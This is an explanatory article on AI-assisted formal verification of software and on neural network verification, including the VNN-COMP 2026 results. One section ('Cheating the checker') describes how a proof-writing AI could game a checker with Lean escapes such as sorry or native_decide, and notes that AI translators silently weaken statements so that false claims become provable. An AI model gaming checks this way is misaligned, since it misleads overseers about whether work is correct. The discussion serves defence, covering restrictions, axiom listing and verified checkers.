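In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied similar methods to the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the protocol's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions, with over three million lines of proof in Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million lines for the study, so the smaller number may cover only part of the work.

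The DeepMind proofs are about the compiled program, so they cover mistakes in the implementation, such as a message counter that wraps round to zero, as well as mistakes in the protocol.

They verified a small program built for the purpose, which uses the parts of Signal's library that set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages in it. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the library, presumably including group conversations, or the app that displays the messages. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026), the code meets the security properties "the team specified". DeepMind has released the proofs, so outsiders can check whether those properties are the right ones. As with nearly all practical cryptography, security also depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

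*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that the verification took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. The researchers also ran AlphaProof Code on older versions of Signal with flaws that its developers had since fixed. The tool identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified.

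That control matters because a careless specification might be so weak that a broken program would satisfy it, and this one evidently wasn't. But the control only tests for flaws that somebody already knows about. The 2005 Wi-Fi proof might well have passed a similar check against the attacks known in 2005, yet it left out the reinstalled key.

### An operating system, an x86 program and a chip

AI agents have also verified software that earlier teams would have avoided. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they proved properties of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT developed for teaching. Unlike the verified version of seL4, xv6 runs on several cores at once and accepts interrupts while kernel code is running. It also shares memory with devices that can write to it at any time. The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't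 depend on the compiler being correct.

The work found 11 bugs in xv6, a program that many students have read closely. It also found one bug in the standard RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. Other proofs depend on both the model and the tool.

The xv6 theorems show that the kernel doesn't crash and that a few small programs run correctly on it. They don't show that a program will ever finish its work, so a kernel that stopped responding could still satisfy them. They also don't show that one program can't spy on another, which seL4's team had proved for their own kernel by 2014.

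Nearly all of this work is about RISC-V, because its instructions are comparatively simple to describe. Most servers and many personal computers have x86 processors, whose instructions are more complicated. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof about an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to exit. The program uses glibc, the C library found on most Linux systems, which does a lot of work before the programmer's own code begins. To compare two pieces of text, glibc uses 316 instructions with 45 jumps on the test machine, while the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps.

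The theorem holds only if the processor matches the one on which the team developed the proof and Linux grants the program's requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, though it limits what the program may do before crashing. However, the project had been running for only about six weeks, and most of the effort went into a model and tools that later proofs can reuse.

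*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project that extended down to the chip. In five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions, Hickey directed a group of agents that produced a verified compiler, a simple operating system and a RISC-V processor, and sent the design for manufacture. Hickey read none of the proofs. The chip is only partly verified. In the design first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit, came from descriptions that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the rest of the circuit design directly. The project relied on SAT solvers rather than Lean to check that the design matched the circuits built from it.

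Hickey is a specialist who once built a proof assistant, so the project doesn't show that an ordinary programmer could do the same. In two weeks of mathematical work, the project's log of caught errors reached number 256, but no incorrect proof entered the record, which Lean's checker more or less guarantees. The errors were elsewhere, such as in claims that went beyond what someone had measured, or in statements that meant something slightly different from what they appeared to mean.

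### Who writes the specification

Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, think the difficulty now lies in two questions that a proof checker can't answer. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), they separate whether the mathematical model matches the program from whether the specification matches what people want. If an AI system writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, both can be wrong without anyone noticing.

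The database etcd uses a protocol called Raft to keep its copies consistent. Researchers asked Claude to model etcd's version of Raft in TLA+, a language for describing such systems. Claude's model was very close to the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across several leading AI systems, such models scored close to 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program.

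A bad specification can make a false claim provable. In one study, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false statement to translate into Lean, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system's translation required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, and a checker would accept a proof of it. Every specially trained translator in the study silently made changes of this kind, and those best at translating correct statements did so most often.

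Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5 per cent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 per cent. Asking another model to check the specification helps, but in a study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges still missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

These numbers come from cases where a model had to infer the meaning. The projects described above mostly avoided this. Anthropic and Theorem generated their theorems mechanically from tests that people had written, and CryptoProver verified the encryption routine ChaCha20 against its public standard. Neither approach lets the prover substitute an easier statement, but both require a test or standard that someone has already written.

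When a language has no precise written definition, as is the case for Python, testing and review can make an AI model's description of it more trustworthy. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. Before anyone proved anything about a translated function, the project tested it against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent had to approve the result. The translation covers 16 per cent of CPython so far. The project has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

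The proofs still apply only to the copy, and testing can't rule out that it differs from the original on some untested input. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a translation program that follows fixed rules, ideally one that somebody has proved correct, as Leroy did for CompCert. Correcting one rule in such a program corrects every translation that uses it. They agree that AI-written models find real bugs. A bug report is easy to confirm by running the original program, so it is useful even if the model that led to it was wrong elsewhere.

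Hickey tried to make specifications easier to read. For each one, the agents also wrote a simpler version and proved that it follows from the full one. Readers who see only the simple version may underestimate what the project proved but can't overestimate it. They still have to decide whether the simple version describes what they want.

### Cheating the checker

A model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof might also find ways around the checker. Lean has several features that could be used this way, though they also have legitimate uses. `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so that people can leave a gap and fill it later. `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. `implemented_by` lets the computer run different code from the code the proof is about.

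*Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating proof agents, deals with this by restricting the agent that writes the code. That agent may edit only the space between certain markers, can't change the specification or the theorem, and may not use any of those three commands. Hickey used a tool to list the axioms behind every theorem, which exposes most such tricks. These measures take little effort, and they work as long as someone remembers to apply them. At libcrux, the build settings turned off the checking of some proofs, apparently without intent to deceive.

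The checker could also have a bug that lets it accept a false proof. Kleppmann called the checker a small program that is itself verified, but Lim and colleagues still include Rocq's checker in what a reader must trust to accept the Anthropic and Theorem proofs, along with the compiler that built it and the computer it runs on. A person who writes a proof by hand is unlikely to hit such a bug, but an AI system that makes millions of attempts is more likely to, whether or not it is looking for one.

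One remedy is to verify the checker. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, each supplied with a safety proof. Its developers ran Keel and an older, unverified checker on about 64 million deliberately damaged proofs. Some of these proofs made the older checker perform an operation that C leaves undefined, and others triggered internal warnings that can halt the machine under some settings. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The test was still worth doing because Keel's own proof assumes that the compiler and the memory behave as its model describes.

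Another remedy is to run the same proof through a second checker written by different people. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in each checker. This is practical because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, and it would work for both Lean and Rocq. It would not catch errors in the processor model or the specification, which both checkers would take as given. Proofs about binaries also remove the need to trust the compiler, but they depend more heavily on the processor model, in which the xv6 project found a mistake.

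### What a user of a verified library gets

Kleppmann was right that proofs would become cheaper. Within a year, AI agents were producing proofs that would once have taken a team of experts years, or that nobody would have attempted. But formal verification is not yet mainstream. AI companies, universities, security firms and a few specialists did most of the work described here, and Lim and colleagues still describe routine verification as a goal. Some ordinary software teams have begun to use the same tools to look for bugs. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic reported 16 fixes to one product after a few short prompts. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, fixing bugs is different from showing that a product is correct.

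Suppose a company uses one of the 123 libraries to read files that strangers upload. The company might want protection in several situations:

| Situation | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|
| A malicious 10 MB file, with the same calls as the fuzz test, on the modelled RISC-V machine | Yes. The program doesn't crash |
| The same file on an x86 or ARM computer | No, though many bugs in the source code would have shown up on RISC-V too |
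| A 100 MB file | No, unless someone repeats the proof with a higher limit |
| The same functions called in a different order | No |
| Several threads using the library at once | No |
| A file that makes the library return a wrong answer | Only if the fuzz test checks the answer |

The second row applies to almost everyone. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem's acknowledgement that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", with a different C library from the one in the proofs. The theorem gives these users good evidence about the source code, much better than a long fuzzing campaign with the same test would, but it doesn't prove the same result for the program they run.

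Users also need the right version. If Claude had to patch a library before proving it safe, the theorem applies to the patched copy, and the company benefits only when the library's maintainers accept the patch and the company installs it. This can take years. The security researcher Rogers found a series of faults in cJSON, a library for reading JSON data, that affected every version up to 1.7.19. Others had already reported several of them, in a few cases years earlier, and some of those reports included a patch that nobody had merged.

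## How a neural network is verified

The proofs described so far follow somebody's reasons for thinking that a program works, such as that two programs can't print at once because there is only one token. Nobody can give reasons like this for a trained network, so a verifier has to calculate from the weights. It nearly always checks whether the output satisfies a given inequality for every input in a given region.

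A network that classifies images computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose x is a particular photograph, c is the class the network picks for it, and y_j(x′) is the score of class j on some other image x′. The network is robust at x, within a distance δ, if:

```
for every image x′ and every class j other than c:
    if |x′_i − x_i| ≤ δ for every pixel value i,
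    then y_c(x′) − y_j(x′) > 0
```

With ten classes, there are nine inequalities to prove. The statement is in effect a Hoare triple with the network in place of the program. Proving it doesn't show that c is the right class, so a network that classifies a photograph of a cat as a lorry, and does the same for every slightly altered copy, is still robust at that photograph.

### A network with two ReLUs

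Suppose x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and a network computes:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y  = h1 − h2
```

The property to prove is that y is always greater than −0.5.

The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only ranges, like the tool in the first section. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to show whether y can fall below −0.5. In fact y can't be −1, because h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h2 is 1 only when x1 is 1. The range includes −1 because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as independent, although they depend on the same inputs.

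The exact method is to split the problem into two cases:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2.
- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0, and y = x1 + x2.

In both cases y is at least 0, which is more than the property requires. The split works because a ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, so the whole network is linear once the verifier fixes which side each ReLU's input is on. Finding the smallest value of a linear formula over a box is easy.

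Only h2 needed a split, because x1 + x2 is never negative, so h1 is always "on". With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2^n cases, which is about a million for twenty ReLUs.

The number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur depends strongly on the number of inputs, as well as the number of ReLUs. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer divides the square of possible inputs along a straight line. 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, each corresponding to one combination, which is far fewer than 2^100. But if a network has 100 inputs that can each be positive or negative, and a separate ReLU for each input, all 2^100 combinations occur.

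### Boolean formulas written as networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their argument turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The translation is as follows:

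| In the formula | In the network |
|---|---|
| A variable | An input, with 1 for true and 0 for false |
| not x | 1 − x |
| q1 or q2 or q3 | 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) |
| All n clauses are true | The clause outputs add up to n |

The third line equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. So the network's output can reach n exactly when the formula can be true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore give a fast method for every 3-SAT formula, and hence for every problem in the large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

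The inputs also have to be kept away from values such as 0.5, where x and "not x" both count as half true and a network could satisfy a formula that contradicts itself. Katz and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, for a very small ε. As printed, this doesn't work, because at x = 0.5 both terms are 0 and the input passes. A simple fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0, which leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

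Their proof had another gap. For a problem to be in NP, every "yes" answer must have a short piece of evidence. Here the evidence is an input that violates the property, and writing it down might have taken an enormous number of digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied the missing bound on the number of digits. The theorem therefore holds, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one layer.

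NP-completeness describes the worst case, and SAT solvers routinely solve large formulas. The annual competition for neural network verification tools now includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, whose answers the organisers know in advance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools settled all 100 correctly.

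Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, could already avoid most of the 2^n cases. It extended the simplex method, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allowed mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, repaired them one at a time, and split a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. After splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, it could often work out the state of all the others. Reluplex settled eight simple questions about real networks, each within 93 seconds, while two leading general-purpose SMT solvers settled none of them in four hours per question.

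### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Today's leading tools first replace each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which gives a quick bound on the output. They split into cases only if that bound is too loose to prove the property.

In the small network, h2 is ReLU(z), where z = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. The straight line (z + 1)/2 joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the graph never rises above it. Replacing h2 with this line can therefore only make y smaller:

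```
y = (x1 + x2) − h2
  ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
  = x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2
  ≥ −1/2
```

This bound is much better than the −1 from interval arithmetic, because x1 and x2 remain in the formula until the last line and can partly cancel. But the proof still fails, because the property requires y to be greater than −0.5 and the bound allows y to equal −0.5. The tool then has to split on the sign of z, and the analysis of each half is exact.

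For a deeper network, the tool works backwards from the output, replacing the ReLUs one layer at a time, until it has a linear formula in the inputs alone. This is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly.

For z between −1 and 1, any line α × z with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. To show that h2 is never negative, α = 0 gives the exact bound, while α = 1 gives only h2 ≥ −1. To show that h2 is never less than z, α = 1 gives the exact bound and α = 0 gives a weak one. Each undecided ReLU has its own α, and the best values depend on the property, so the tool adjusts them all in many small steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every choice gives a true bound, so the tool can stop early and still have a valid bound, though it may be weaker.

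Splitting gives the tool a new fact to use, such as z ≥ 0 in one of the halves. Earlier tools passed these facts to a general solver for linear inequalities, which was slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) puts them into the bound itself. If z ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, subtracting β × z from a quantity can't increase it, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the original. In the half where z ≥ 0, for example, h2 equals z. Over the whole square z can be as low as −1, but subtracting β × z with β = 1 gives z − z = 0, which proves that h2 ≥ 0. The tool adjusts the β's together with the α's. This made verification up to a thousand times faster than with the general solvers.

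The full procedure, called branch-and-bound, then looks like this:

1. Search for a counterexample with a fast attack, which follows the network's slopes towards a violation. If it finds one, the property is false.
2. Compute linear bounds for the whole region. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise choose an undecided ReLU and split the problem in two.
4. Bound each half, discard the ones that are proved, and split the rest again.

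If no unproved subproblems are left, the property holds. A graphics processor can work on a large batch of subproblems at once. For ReLU networks the method is complete in principle, since after enough splits every ReLU is decided and the bounds are exact, but the number of subproblems may double at each level. Much recent work is on reducing this number. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to the α,β-CROWN tool that cuts away the parts of each subproblem that are already proved. On one family of control problems, this addition more than halved both the problem size and the running time.

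A tool can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. If we cut the square of possible inputs in the small example into 16 equal squares, even interval arithmetic proves that y is at least −0.25 in each. Cutting five inputs into four parts each gives 1,024 boxes, which a tool can easily check. But a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each into four parts produces a number of boxes that is 1,850 digits long.

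### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Suppose a network contains a value z that always lies between 1 and 3. Replacing z with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) leaves the result unchanged, but adds two ReLUs that a verifier can't classify in advance as active or inactive. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes similar changes to produce harder test problems for verifiers.

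Certified training aims to make the network itself easier to verify. In its simplest form, the training program takes a small box around each training image and uses interval arithmetic to find the lowest score the network might give the right class inside that box and the highest it might give the others. It then adjusts the weights to improve these worst-case scores, rather than the scores on the image itself. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which leaves fewer ReLUs undecided.

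Accuracy suffers partly because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of possible outputs. In the small example, it allowed for y = −1, which no input produces. Training on such bounds makes a network worse at telling images apart in order to prevent errors that could never happen. Newer methods reduce this loss of accuracy by combining the interval bounds with the worst images that an attack can find.

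Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for six networks trained in this mixed way. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the second column shows how far each one may change. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved robust. The last column shows the share it left undecided after 1,000 seconds per image.

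| Images | Change allowed | Network | Correct | Proved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

With ordinary training, a network classifies well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, which are hard for a person to see, leaves a network that misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, quote an earlier verdict that certified training leads to "drastically reduced standard accuracy", and this is still true for changes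 of this size.

A network with a low "proved" figure isn't necessarily fragile. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower figure, but subtracting the proved and unsettled images from the correct ones leaves about 11 per cent for both networks. These are images the network gets right but for which the verifier found a harmful change. The wide network may therefore be just as robust as the standard one, and only harder to verify.

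### ACAS Xu

The best-known verified networks are prototypes for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. This system, ACAS Xu, is the drone version of ACAS X, the planned successor to the TCAS collision-avoidance system on large airliners. For ACAS X, engineers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified avionics. So researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table, and these took up less than 3 megabytes.

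There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft will be at the same height (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The advice is either "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) or a turn to the left or right, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

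Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a fault could lie between the ones they tried. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties. The third concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching:

```
if   1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800 feet
and  −0.06 ≤ direction of the intruder ≤ 0.06 radians
and  intruder's heading relative to one's own ≥ 3.10 radians
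and  own speed ≥ 980 feet per second
and  intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second
then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

A heading of 3.14 radians would be exactly opposite. The next table compares the 2017 results for all ten properties with those of PyRAT, one of three tools that settled every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues list the 2026 problems by number rather than by property, but their order and the pattern of counterexamples fit the original ten. Where a property covers several networks, the 2017 time is an average, and the 2026 results are for the same networks.

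| Property | Networks | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | True for 41, 2.7 hours each; 4 unfinished | True for all, 1–3 seconds each |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | False for 35, true for 1; 38 minutes each | False for 34, true for 2; at most 25 seconds each |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | True, 11 minutes each | True, 1–3 seconds each |
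| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear" | 42 | True, 5 minutes each | True, usually 1–2 seconds each |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | True, 5.4 hours | True, 3.2 seconds |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | True, 50 hours | True, 10.3 seconds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | False, 1.8 seconds |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False, 11 hours | False, 1.4 seconds |
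| 9. Intruder near, last advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | True, 28 hours | True, 2.1 seconds |
| 10. Intruder far away, last advice "strong left": "clear" | 1 | True, 5.5 hours | True, 1.6 seconds |

Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since the 2026 tools could use a graphics processor. But better methods clearly matter too, because a deliberately simple tool in the same competition, which computes linear bounds but never splits, settled only 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems.

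The two sets of results disagree about property 2. In 2017 Reluplex reported a counterexample for 35 of the 36 networks, while PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and the third tool, Vibecheck, each found one for only 34. One of the 2017 counterexamples was therefore probably wrong, unless the problem had since changed slightly. Rounding is a likely cause. Reluplex used floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, and Katz and colleagues warned that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. The network also rounds when it runs, but many verifiers treat its numbers as exact. Their proofs can therefore fail on a real machine, as with the absolute-value function, though here only when the output is very close to the limit.

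The size of the region also affects how long verification takes. Katz and colleagues proved that one of the networks was robust around several points. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1, because a larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided.

### Why these properties could be written down

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "an intruder straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities. The outputs are five fixed pieces of advice. A table already gave an answer for every situation, so when property 8 failed, the researchers could compare the network with the table and confirm that the network was at fault. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

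A network receives a photograph as thousands of colour values, and nobody has written an inequality that picks out the images containing a pedestrian. A robustness property avoids this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled and requiring only that nearby images get the same answer.

Even for ACAS Xu, the specified properties were not always right. Property 2 turned out to be false for nearly every network, but the researchers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn, they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away.

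The ten properties also cover much less than the claim that the drone will not collide. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They are less than a second from meeting, so a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly change their paths. The property rules out an absurd answer, but it doesn't show that the network gives good advice early enough to help. Proving that following the advice prevents collisions would also require a model of how both aircraft move after each piece of advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work of this kind on the table version of ACAS X.

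## What the neural network verification competition measures

Since 2020, researchers who build neural network verifiers have compared them each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2026 edition tested thirteen tools on 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The competition gives the broadest available picture of what these tools can do. A high score is easy to misread because it depends on who chose the problems and on how the organisers decide that an answer is right.

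### Rules and scoring

A problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks and properties come in standard file formats, and the organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon computers of equal cost. Each team picks either a machine with many processor cores or one with a graphics processor, and supplies the settings for its tool. A benchmark is a set of related problems, and the people who propose it set its time limits. The average limit per problem ranges from 20 seconds for a classifier of sentences to an hour for the six problems in the Collins Aerospace benchmark.

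As Ladner and colleagues explain, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets nothing for running out of time. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which means a benchmark of 12 problems about control systems counts as much as one of 1,080 problems about sentences.

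One wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, but a tool still gains on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 93.75 per cent. SobolBox, for example, tries a spread of inputs, searches near the most promising ones for extreme outputs, and answers that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks, where it received credit for 79 properties it had not proved.

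### The 2026 results

The main ranking covers 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. "Wrong" includes counterexamples that failed the organisers' check.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems settled | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 53% | 1 |
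| Bright | 1,000.5 | 61% | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 50% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46% | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 46% | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 17% | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 8% | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, settled 3,164 problems: 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of all the problems come from the sentence benchmark, where it settled every one. On the rest it settled 91 per cent.

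If NeuralSAT had left its 94 wrong answers blank, it would have avoided the penalty and finished third, one place higher. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples.

Vibecheck, a tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code write over two months, came second in its first year. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But when Vibecheck reports that a property holds, it supplies no proof that others can check, whereas a checker confirms every step of a proof that an AI system writes in Lean. The competition's rules don't require checkable proofs from any tool, and Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal. For now, the organisers notice a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample or they know the answer in advance, so the true number of wrong answers may be higher.

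### What the tools had to prove

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights in each network | Property | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Same answer when one pixel, several or all of them change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Same answer after small changes to the colours | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to the colours | 127 | 33 | 40 |
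| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | Same answer when the camera moves or turns slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same answer when colour values change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same answer when colour values change by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| safeNLP | About 4,000 | Same class everywhere in a box around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |

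The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, an image classifier and the largest network in the competition, but left more than a third of the problems about the tiny transformers undecided. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, so most of the network's ReLU inputs stay on the same side of zero and the verifier has few cases to split. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, also multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Straight lines fit these products less closely than they fit a ReLU.

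The two transformers are also much simpler than the ones people use. They have two and three layers, and they classify only 60 and 62 per cent of their test images correctly. They also replace one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The permitted change, 1/255, is the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

MetaRoom covers only tiny movements of a robot's indoor camera: a shift of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of about 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN still found violations in 6 of the 100 problems. These violations may not be images a camera could produce, because the property covers every image whose pixel values lie within the ranges seen during the movement.

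The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 so they can run on cheap hardware. No tool proved any of their properties in 2025 or 2026, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to most of them.

The only language benchmark is safeNLP. One of its two networks detects people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other detects medical questions. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, which nobody verified, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark reduces this list to 30 numbers, which the small network classifies. The benchmark's designers stated each property by taking a sentence, generating variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and drawing the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all of them. The network then had to give the right class everywhere in the box. It failed for 61 per cent of the boxes, though the failing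 point may not correspond to any sentence. When the property holds, it covers the variants that the designers generated, but a new rephrasing could land outside the box.

OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as either vision transformer. Leading developers now rarely publish the sizes of their models.

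### How the choice of problems affects the scores

The six networks with certified training, described in the previous section, show how much the choice of problems affects the results. α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent of the 60,000 problems in their complete test sets undecided, but 37 per cent of the 60 used in the competition. Konstantin Kaulen, who assembled this benchmark, had sorted the problems by how long α,β-CROWN spent on them and chose 18 of the 60 from those it had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The competition also allowed only about six minutes per problem.

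Other benchmarks leave out easy problems too. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude images that a basic version of linear bounds can handle, so SuperSimple, which computes linear bounds but never splits, proved nothing on either. But it settled 149 of 150 malware detection problems, which don't seem to have been filtered this way. These scores can't be averaged into a general success rate for neural network verification, because the proposers chose how hard to make the problems.

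The object-detection benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a system that draws boxes around objects in a picture, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. A property counts as proved if at least one box still identifies the object. α,β-CROWN settled 92 per cent of these problems, but this doesn't show that the system would detect every pedestrian in a picture, which a driver would want to know.

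Contestants also propose many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24 in the main ranking, one of them with outside collaborators, and the developers of several other tools proposed some too. A benchmark enters the main ranking if at least half the participants vote for it. Letting contestants propose and choose benchmarks probably favours problems that existing methods can handle, but it also means that people who understand the tools' weaknesses design the tests.

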